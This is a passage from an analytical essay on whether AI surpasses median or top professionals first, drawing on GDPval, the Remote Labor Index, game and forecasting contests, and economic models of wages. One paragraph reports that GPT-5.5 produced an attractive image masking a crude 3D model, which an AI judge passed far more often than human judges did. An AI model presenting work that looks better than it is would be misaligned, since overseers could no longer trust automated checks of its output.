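OpenAI's reported results count a tie as a success for AI. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent consisted of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 67 per cent, which places it between the 67th and 73rd percentiles. When ties count as successes, equal performance also gives a score above 50 per cent. If two equally good professionals tied 14 per cent of the time, each would win or tie 57 per cent of comparisons.

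The experts in the test, however, were probably better than the median worker in their occupations, so AI should rank higher among all practitioners than among them. OpenAI's team accepted fewer than a tenth of the people who applied to write tasks, and looked for records of promotion and professional recognition. Graders also agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and random disagreement pulls any win rate towards 50 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok occasionally gave its own name, so the comparison was not perfectly blind.

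The choice of tasks is the bigger limitation. Each task came with everything needed to do it, and the professionals who graded the work rated 89 per cent of them well specified. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, so that the model had to find the relevant data and decide how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. The test also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on private data or on a firm's own software. The models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a person under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

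AI has therefore very likely passed the median professional at well-defined office tasks. It may have passed the best too, but a win rate against one professional per task can't show that, because the test doesn't identify the best people in an occupation.

The cost of checking limits what a high win rate is worth. A task in the graded set took a professional 404 minutes on average, and checking AI's version took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets AI try once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if AI's version is worse. The expected time is

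T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R the checking time, w the win rate and H the time by hand. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39 per cent, so T, the total time with AI, is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but by this formula using it would make the person only 1.12 times as fast. AI saves no time until its win rate reaches about 28 per cent. Even a model that won every time would make the professional no more than 3.6 times as fast if checking still took 109 minutes.

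Some employers might use AI work without checking it. Experts who re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost rated about 3 per cent of its failures as catastrophic, meaning that using the work could do real harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. They most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. The researchers didn't ask how often the professionals' own work was catastrophic, so it is hard to say whose work is riskier to use unchecked.

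### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on work that clients had commissioned. Its 240 projects were selected from past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, plus a few projects from elsewhere. Each includes the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours and $633. Three people compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

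Projects in the public sample include a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took 30. Brand and Burnham compared both tests with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Past freelance projects |
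| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Short text answers | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what is needed |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In October 2025 the best automation rate was 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November, about 99 projects, while Opus 5.5 scored roughly 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent. Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's ranking of short office tasks, but Fable completes nearly twice as many whole projects.

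AI initially scored much lower on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* than on GDPval, and the two differ most in the kind of work they test. At launch, AI's failures on RLI included amateurish drawings and models, missing pieces, files that would not open, and a house whose design changed from one view to the next. RLI reports that the early successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and finding data. Tougher human competition is unlikely to explain the gap, since RLI's freelancers charged about $22 an hour on average, while GDPval's tasks come to about $54 an hour at median American wages.

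The percentile formula assumes that AI's quality forms a single bell curve, so it would misleadingly put 41.3 per cent between the 38th and 41st percentiles, a little below the median professional. The early results look more like two groups of projects, some that AI did as well as a professional and many that it could not finish to a usable standard, so an average describes neither group.

In July, success rates in the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed went up, the opposite of the pattern in GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. In this kind of work, how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do it.

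Part of the rise came from giving models more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, models at first had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent with an improved set-up, so better models account for most of the later gains.

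AI could also cost more than freelancers on these projects. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each, and with a success rate of 15.8 per cent, each project a client would accept could cost up to about $950. The average freelancer charged $633. Fable 5.2 succeeded more often, so it would need fewer attempts for each accepted project.

People still have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until its average matched the human verdicts. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude, and a judge had to open it in the right program to notice. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a test with AI graders can show which model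 is better even if it exaggerates how good they all are.

### Steady progress and sudden scores

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based O*NET tasks. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. This larger study points to steadier progress than the rise from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent in four months suggests.

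The two findings are compatible, because a project counts towards the automation rate only once AI's work on it is good enough for a client. If many projects are just below that standard, a small improvement on every project can push dozens over it together. The tasks also differ, since Mertens and colleagues studied only written tasks that a language model could attempt, whereas much of the index consists of video, sound and 3D design.

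Gradual improvement across the board would also mean that AI gets better at easy and hard tasks at the same time. Employers would see the easy ones automated first only because AI needed less improvement to do them.

AI has so far changed the economy less than its scores on separate tasks might suggest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* noted in early 2026 that models had matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. That February, an Epoch researcher tried to hand his work over to AI, and it failed every task.

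By October the results were much better. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standard they expect of staff. The models had to find the context for themselves, as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. This doesn't mean that Epoch could have used two thirds of the work as it stood, since a report that meets most of the criteria may still need a person to finish it.

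## Games and forecasting contests: from average to best

Unlike GDPval, games and forecasting contests rank all entrants on a single scale, so they show who is best. Some have decades of records, which show how long AI took to get from ordinary human performance to the top.

### From beginner to champion

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked at several tasks and tried to find when the first program appeared, when a program first matched a human beginner, and when one first matched or beat the strongest people the group had figures for.

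| Task | Years from first program to beginner | Years from beginner to top | "Top" here means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | better than the best player |
| Draughts | about 4 | about 38 | better than the best player |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | better than the best player |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | about 0 | about 21 | a strong professional |
| Image classification | over 14 | 3 | better than one trained person |

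The dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relied mostly on Wikipedia and found several discrepancies in it. Draughts programs may have reached beginner level as late as 1961, which would shorten the climb from 38 years to 33. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) based its beginner date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The climb ended in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, but how good AlphaStar looks depends on whether it is allowed to issue commands faster than a person can.

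Go programs rarely entered human tournaments in the early years, so they had no ratings, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could conclude only that they were better than beginners by 1987. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017. That May, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the usual rating arithmetic, if the May version could win more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have beaten him more than half the time.

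These figures start from a beginner, so they include the lower half of the human range. Chess ratings let us look at the upper half alone. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 per cent against the weaker player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest recorded human rating at 2882. A strong club player is close to halfway between them, at about 1800, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The best program for home computers was rated 1631 in 1984, and such programs had passed the best humans by 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Home computers thus took about 21 years to climb from just below a strong club player to above the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer, had already beaten the champion Garry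 Kasparov in 1997.

The figure for poker is similar. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, set out to measure the time from average to superhuman play. It dates better-than-average play in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bets, to 1997 and unbeatable play to 2015, 18 years later. But Polaris, a program from 2007, beat a team of six professionals. If beating professionals is enough, getting there from better-than-average play took about ten years.

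### Who counts as average

Developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so the date when programs reached the average player's level is little more than an informed judgement. Image classification has a clearer measure, but very few people have been tested on it. The test allows five guesses, from 1,000 categories, to name what a picture shows. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training, including the researchers, had error rates of 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. The paper's "trained" level is the 5.1 per cent error rate of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories. AI's error rate was 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015.

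*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1 per cent as the average human level, and so dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program halved it. One person's score is treated as the top of the human range in one study and the middle in the other, so the three-year figure is weak evidence.

The number of years AI took to go from average to best also depended on how much effort people put in and how fast computers improved. From 2010 an annual contest drew researchers to image classification, while a few university groups did much of the work on poker. The 1984 chess program ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the 2005 one on a processor 300 times as fast. The list also leaves out skills that AI still hasn't mastered, which biases it towards those that AI mastered quickly.

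### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting has a much better recent record. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared AI bots with professional forecasters in six seasons since mid-2024. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get selected. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

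Metaculus scores each question as

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the professionals gave. Suppose the bots say 60 per cent and the professionals 70. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or +28.8. If 70 per cent was the right probability, the bots lose 2.2 points on average, so a ten-point error in a forecast near the middle costs only about two points.

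Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question for every season with a comparison:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
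| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

In mid-2025 the bots typically assigned about 18 per cent less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3 per cent, far too small to distinguish from luck. Anyone extrapolating from the first four seasons would have expected the gap to stay the same or widen.

The professionals are the top tail of Metaculus users, so a team of the best bots has about matched some of the best human forecasters. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the typical bot was much worse than the best ones.

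The conditions did not clearly favour either side. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and might have had later news. The professionals may also have used AI. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis.

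### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Bots may compete but can't win prizes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In September an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places.

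De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results and does not think they prove that AI is as good as human forecasters. With fifty questions and many bots competing, one may win by luck without being the best forecaster. The team comparison, which shows a tie, is stronger evidence.

The Cup also shows how much "average" depends on who is in the ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple set-up and standard models. In spring 2026 one finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3 per cent. But among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which is below the median. Everyone who beat it was therefore in that smaller group. Most entrants answer too few questions to get near the top, so beating them shows little about skill.

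A similar bot had finished 23rd of 42 regulars in autumn 2025, just below the median. The specialised bots won the Cup a year later. That would put the climb from the median regular to the top at about a year, but the specialised bots had probably passed the median before autumn 2025, so it likely took longer.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also suggests a tie. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading bot, Cassi, scored better than they did, but *The copier line* notes that a bot only as accurate as the superforecasters would get a lead like that by chance about 41 per cent of the time. It also found that 442 of the 527 forecasters in the test would have done better by copying the market price they had seen. AI and people may therefore have similar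 scores partly because both start from the same price.

Forecasting contests use questions with a clear answer and a deadline. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on these questions, but treats its performance on other kinds as an open question. One example is how much a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody can check an answer to that against events in the same way, because only one of the two election results will happen.

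Persuasion has a measurable outcome too. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debate champions may be better at impressing judges than at changing minds, but canvassers raise money for a living, so AI has very likely passed the median professional at fundraising. The comparison doesn't show when AI passed that median, so we can't use it to measure how long AI takes to go from average to best.

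### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that people overestimate the climb from average to best because they compare humans only with one another. A village idiot and Einstein have the same kind of brain, and on a scale that includes a chimpanzee, which is far below both, the two humans are almost at the same point. A steadily improving AI would then take a long time to reach the village idiot but very little longer to pass Einstein. If so, AI would overtake a profession's median and best workers at nearly the same time, and the order would hardly matter. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, adds that the width of the human range determines how long people have between economically important AI and dangerous AI.

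The main evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow comes from games. If he were right, programs should have spent most of their history below that range. Chess and StarCraft programs instead reached beginner level almost at once and then took decades to reach the top, and draughts programs spent about 4 years below the range and 38 inside it. Only image classification fits his view, with more than 14 years below the untrained human level and 3 from there to the trained level.

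The reply is weaker than it looks, because a beginner and a champion differ mostly in how much they have practised. Yudkowsky's comparison concerns what brains are capable of, and a beginner who had studied Go for twenty years might have become a strong player. Programs also reach the bottom of the range easily in games, since a programmer can write down the legal moves and add a little search. But employers hire people for the skill they have, so the range that matters for automation includes differences in training. Among trained people, the range is narrower. Hunter and colleagues estimate that even in complex jobs, a worker at the 99th percentile produces about twice as much as the median worker.

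A narrow range can still take a long time to cross. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines programs that look for a diabetic eye disease in photographs. Eye doctors caught 82 per cent of cases on average and cleared 95 per cent of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88 per cent of cases but cleared only 84 per cent of healthy eyes, so it raised about three times as many false alarms. Google's program matched the doctors in 2016, twenty years later, though Johnson's summary gives the gap as about ten years.

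Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence depends on the same assumption, and describes how people then treat a system that excels at a few tasks as "narrow" and below human level. A contest avoids this problem by scoring one skill, which makes it possible to date AI's climb from average to best. For a whole profession, AI's jagged frontier, with its uneven performance across tasks, makes it hard to give a single date.

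The games show that AI does not always cross the human range quickly, but they are poor evidence of how long it takes now. Programmers built most of the older programs by hand for a single game, on slow computers and with little money. Recent systems learn from large amounts of data and have moved faster in forecasting, on GDPval, and in mathematics, where they went from arithmetic to famous open problems in about three years. For tasks with a clear score and heavy investment, one to three years from median to best is now a more reasonable guess than twenty, though it rests on only a handful of cases. Some timeline models use crossing times as an input, so their results depend on which of these cases they include.

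## Why the order differs between professions

From weaving to mathematics, machines have entered professions at different points, and pay has followed no single pattern.

| Profession | What machines did first | Assisted or autonomous use | What happened to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | Plain cloth in bulk | Autonomous, with a minder | Collapsed before most of the jobs went |
| Telephone operators | Connecting local calls | Autonomous | No clear change for young women in general; many displaced operators moved to lower-paid work |
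| Accounting clerks | Recording and reconciling | Autonomous | Rose |
| Stock clerks | Checking stock and computing prices | Autonomous | Fell |
| Taxi drivers | Knowing the streets | Assisted | Rose slightly less than other workers' pay |
| Support agents | Common requests | Both | Little evidence |
| Freelance writers | Short, generic texts | Both | Fell |
| Programmers | Turning a clear plan into code | Assisted, then increasingly autonomous | Base pay barely changed, but firms hired fewer juniors |
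| Mathematicians | Proving conjectures that others had posed | Autonomous | No figures |

Machines first took over the simple work of weavers, operators, accounting clerks, support agents and writers. In the other four professions, they first took over work that required long training. Machines working alone did not surpass practitioners one by one, from the weakest to the best, in any of the nine professions. The order therefore probably depends more on the tasks and the cost of automating them than on how workers rank.

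### Results that a computer can check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to verify. A developer can let a model attempt a checkable task millions of times, score each attempt automatically, and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who adds that the model must be able to restart the task and make many attempts efficiently. Ease of checking also affects whether people can use the result. A mathematician can rely on a computer-verified proof without following every step, but somebody has to read a legal opinion to check it.

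Mathematics fits this explanation best. AI is ahead of people at proving theorems, which a computer can check, but how good it is at choosing conjectures, which can't be checked that way, is not yet known. Business writing fits worst, because no program can reliably score a press release, yet in early 2023 ChatGPT's unedited texts were better than most professionals'. Leading models still struggled that year with arithmetic, which any calculator can check.

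Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that, on tasks with clear limits and clear scores, AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. This evidence is partly circular, because researchers can only document AI passing experts on tasks where they can score both.

### Examples to learn from

Language models learned to write by imitating text, before developers did much training that rewarded them for passing checks. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) compares older software, which needed explicit rules, to a classical musician who plays only the written notes. He compares AI to a jazz player who improvises from experience.

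If AI learns by imitation, its skill should depend on whose work it imitates. Customer support fits this best, because the AI's supplier weighted the training towards top agents' chats and the weaker agents gained most. A model trained equally on all agents' chats would probably have helped fewer people.

Imitation can't explain the mathematics case, because nobody had written a general proof of the local smoothing conjecture for a model to copy. Together, the two explanations suggest that AI quickly reaches the standard of the work it learned from, then exceeds it where its output can be reliably checked. Small-business advice has neither a reliable check nor much recorded expert work, and AI helped some owners and harmed others.

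### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over a billion years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

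Driving is the best example of a skill that most adults learn without much trouble but that is hard to automate. Waymo took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public in one city. Housework is similar. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks. Fortune (2025) quoted a speaker at its AI conference who said that each household robot could do only one thing.

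Telephone switching fits Moravec's paradox worst, since connecting a local call was easy for both people and machines. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, argues that people overlook such cases. Thousands of tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, are easy for both, and others, such as picking hit songs, are hard for both. Researchers find neither group interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one side and hard for the other, which makes the paradox look like a law. Object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until AI improved dramatically around 2012.

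The essay also expressed doubt that AI could reason well in open-ended fields such as science. Later that year AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, though a proof is the kind of closed problem that the essay's argument implies AI would do well on.

Even if Moravec's paradox holds, it concerns skills that nearly all adults share, such as seeing and gripping. It therefore gives no reason to expect AI to match the median electrician before the best one. It does suggest that both will keep their work longer than we would expect from AI's skill at mathematics.

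### Rare cases

A job can survive after AI has learned nearly all of it, because somebody must handle the remainder. How much this matters depends on reliability. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI agents have a roughly constant chance of going wrong in each hour of work. If so, the chance that an agent completes a task is

success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is how long the task would take a person, and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose T is eight hours. The agent then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. An agent that can sometimes do a day's work may be fit to do only a few minutes of it unsupervised.

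Rare cases protect drivers from automation the most, because a car can't safely drop a difficult situation halfway through a journey. They protect mathematicians the least, because a failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time. In customer support, a chatbot can pass a difficult case to a person, so rare cases protect some agents but not all of them.

### Wages against the cost of machines

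Employers automate work when a machine does it more cheaply, which may be long after a machine can do it. This explanation fits weaving best, since the same kind of loom became profitable in Lancashire long before it did in Ulster, where wages were lower. Mathematics is the worst fit because few people earn a living purely by proving theorems, so there were hardly any wages to save.

Wages may also matter less for AI than they did for looms. Ide and Talamàs point out that owners build or buy physical machines for a particular setting, so old and new ones coexist for years. A mill owner with Horrocks's slow looms had to buy new ones to benefit from Roberts's design, whereas a firm that rents computing power can switch to a better model at once. Using AI still has a cost, because the same computing power could do other work. If that work is worth more, the firm leaves a job to people even though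 AI could do it.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

What AI can do doesn't settle who gains from it. In the model of Ide and Talamàs, that depends on whether AI can work alone. A person's knowledge is the share of problems that he or she can solve, from 0 to 1. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, but each question takes some of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support

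n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers, where z is the workers' knowledge and h is the time a question takes, as a fraction of the time one job takes. If h is one half and the workers can solve 60 per cent of problems, a solver can support five of them. The least knowledgeable people become workers and the most knowledgeable become solvers, who earn more because they can apply their knowledge to several people's problems.

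The table applies the model's equations after adding AI that can solve 60 per cent of problems, with plenty of computing power to run it. People's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a solved problem is worth 1.

| Earnings | No AI | AI only advises | AI can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.47 | 2.00 |

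AI that only advises is nearly free because it has no other use. The least knowledgeable person asks it about every problem, solves 60 per cent of them with its help and keeps the income. The most knowledgeable person earns slightly less because AI competes with them as an adviser.

AI that can work alone costs 0.6 per job to rent, since it could earn that much by itself. The most knowledgeable person supervises five AI workers and earns 5 × (1 − 0.6), or 2. The least knowledgeable person competes with those AI workers and gets worse help, because the best solvers have moved to supervising AI. In this example, that person gains from autonomous AI only once it solves more than about 71 per cent of problems.

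This matches the contrast between customer support and programming. In the support-agent trials, AI advised the agents and the weakest gained most, while programming firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. Ide and Talamàs also cite job advertisements showing that, after ChatGPT's release, openings for entry-level office work fell and openings for executives rose.

Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that there is more work than people and AI together can do, so nobody is unemployed. When Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The model also ranks people and AI on one scale, so a person who knows more than the AI can solve everything it can. If the AI solves the easiest 60 per cent of problems, someone who can solve 70 per cent would solve only a quarter of the rest.

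*The Turing Valley* (2024) doesn't rank problems on a single scale of difficulty. In its model, machines pass the problems they can't solve to people, and a person gains if they are more likely to solve these than a problem picked at random. This is plausible when AI's abilities are uneven, and it would allow a person of middling knowledge to gain even from AI that solves more problems overall than they do.

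### Gaps that narrow and then widen

Early experiments mostly found that AI narrowed the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers, but several economists expect the gap to widen as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows how this can happen when a job has two tasks and AI does only one. Suppose output is the square root of the product of the two task scores. A weaker worker scores 4 on both tasks and a stronger worker scores 9 on both. AI can do the first task, and each worker uses it only if it scores higher than they do.

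| AI's score on the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first only the weaker worker uses AI, so the gap narrows. Once AI is better than both at the first task, both use it there, and the stronger worker's advantage on the second task is multiplied by the AI's better work on the first. Inequality then rises when measured in units, since the gap becomes larger than it was without AI, but falls when measured as a ratio, since the stronger worker produces only 1.5 times as much as the weaker one, down from 2.25 times. If AI later becomes better than both at the second task too, the gap disappears, as in the last row of the five-worker example.

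This pattern requires that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between Americans' scores in the mathematical and verbal parts of a college entrance test, which suggests that this is true of much office work. It may not be true inside a firm that hires people of similar overall ability, since someone weak at one task must be strong at another to be hired. If people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other, AI can widen the gap from the start. Benzell and Myers list ten experiments, seven of which found that AI narrowed the gap. The other three concerned investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

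In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) reach a similar result. They identify judgement as the skill that AI leaves to people, who need it to spot what to improve next and to know what to do with a result. As AI carries out more of the work, workers with poor technique catch up, but those who see more opportunities can use a better tool more often. In a debating experiment they describe, AI made the weaker debaters' arguments clearer but improved the stronger debaters' rebuttals and credibility.

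The translation experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) is evidence on the other side. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut slower translators' time by 21 per cent and faster translators' time by 5 per cent, so better models kept narrowing the gap. But the models date from 2024 or earlier and the translators had little to decide, so the experiment may have covered only the phase in which AI narrows the gap. Programming may already have reached the point where the gap starts to widen, since experienced developers seem to get more from agents.

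Gaps could also widen because AI changes how people learn. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers whose skill grows with effort. AI reduces the effort most of them need to make, but those who can recognise its mistakes may keep making an effort, so over time the workforce can split into skilled and unskilled groups. The paper cites a trial in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI were not measurably faster than those without it and scored 17 per cent lower on a test of what they had learned.

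### Easier entry and lower pay

These models hold the membership of a profession fixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, instead ask how many outsiders could enter. Like Autor and Thompson, they give each occupation a required level of expertise. AI can lower that level by automating the hardest tasks or by helping people do them. More people then qualify, which pushes pay down. AI also makes each worker more productive, which raises demand and pushes pay up. Whether an occupation's pay rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

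Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate the expertise that 19,265 tasks require, with and without AI. Productivity gains from AI rise almost steadily with the expertise an occupation requires. The number of people who newly qualify for an occupation also rises with expertise at first but drops sharply at the top, because few people are close to qualifying as, say, a surgeon, even with AI help. Pay in their simulation therefore rises most at the top. Workers in upper-middle occupations become much more productive but also face many new competitors. Pay at the bottom rises a little as workers leave for better jobs. Easier entry reduces inequality between occupations, but productivity gains increase it by more.

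The sizes of the simulated effects are uncertain because nobody can yet verify the ratings of how AI changes each task. The simulation also leaves out new kinds of work and how fast firms adopt AI. Job advertisements give partial support. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of 39 countries in which wages rose slightly after ChatGPT's release in jobs whose lower-skill tasks AI could do. Hosseini and Lichtinger report from the same study that advertised wages did not rise where automation lowered the expertise required. That fits their model but isn't evidence that easier entry has cut anyone's pay.

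### Could AI restore middle-skill work?

Autor sees easier entry as an opportunity. Computers made information easy to get, but people still had to make decisions with it, so computers raised the value of doctors, lawyers and managers while eliminating much clerical and factory work. AI can support the decisions themselves. Autor argues that it could let people with solid but less elite training do some of the work that only top professionals do now, which would bring back well-paid jobs in the middle and make health care and legal help cheaper.

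The main example, American nurse practitioners, has little to do with AI. They are nurses with a further degree who diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, as only doctors once could. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Electronic records helped, but the profession exists because its founders set up training and certification and won changes in the law despite doctors' opposition.

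Autor doesn't expect AI to turn anyone into an expert. An amateur who follows an online video to replace an old fuse box may get an electric shock, while an electrician may find the same video useful. Autor calls the argument a claim about what is possible, not a forecast.

The argument assumes that AI's main role will be to advise people who make the decisions. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the least knowledgeable gain most when AI plays that role. If AI can make and carry out decisions itself, employers have less reason to train nurses or paralegals to do so with its help. Autor wrote in early 2024 that robots able to work in unpredictable places were still far off, and cited the slow progress of self-driving cars. Driverless taxis have since spread to several American cities, and AI agents now complete many programming tasks alone.

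Even at the time, some of the evidence was weaker than Autor suggested. He took Noy and Zhang's experiment as a sign that workers applied their own judgement to ChatGPT's drafts, but many participants with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited.

The assumption is safest where the law requires a qualified person to decide, as it often does in medicine. Governments could extend such rules to other work, though Ide and Talamàs calculate that total output is lower when AI may only advise. Programming, which Autor also lists, has no such rule. As Autor hoped, people outside software now write working code with AI almost as reliably as software staff do. But firms that adopted AI have hired fewer juniors, who used to learn the trade by writing code.

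## What each order implies for forecasts of transformative AI

A forecast of transformative AI usually gives a date for a milestone, and most milestones compare AI with a person, such as a typical adult, the median professional or the best researcher in a field. If AI overtakes workers from the weakest to the best, it reaches these milestones in a predictable sequence. If it masters elite work first, it could match the best researchers while still failing at things a typical adult can do. A forecaster who waits for one milestone is therefore assuming something about the order.

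### Who AI has to match

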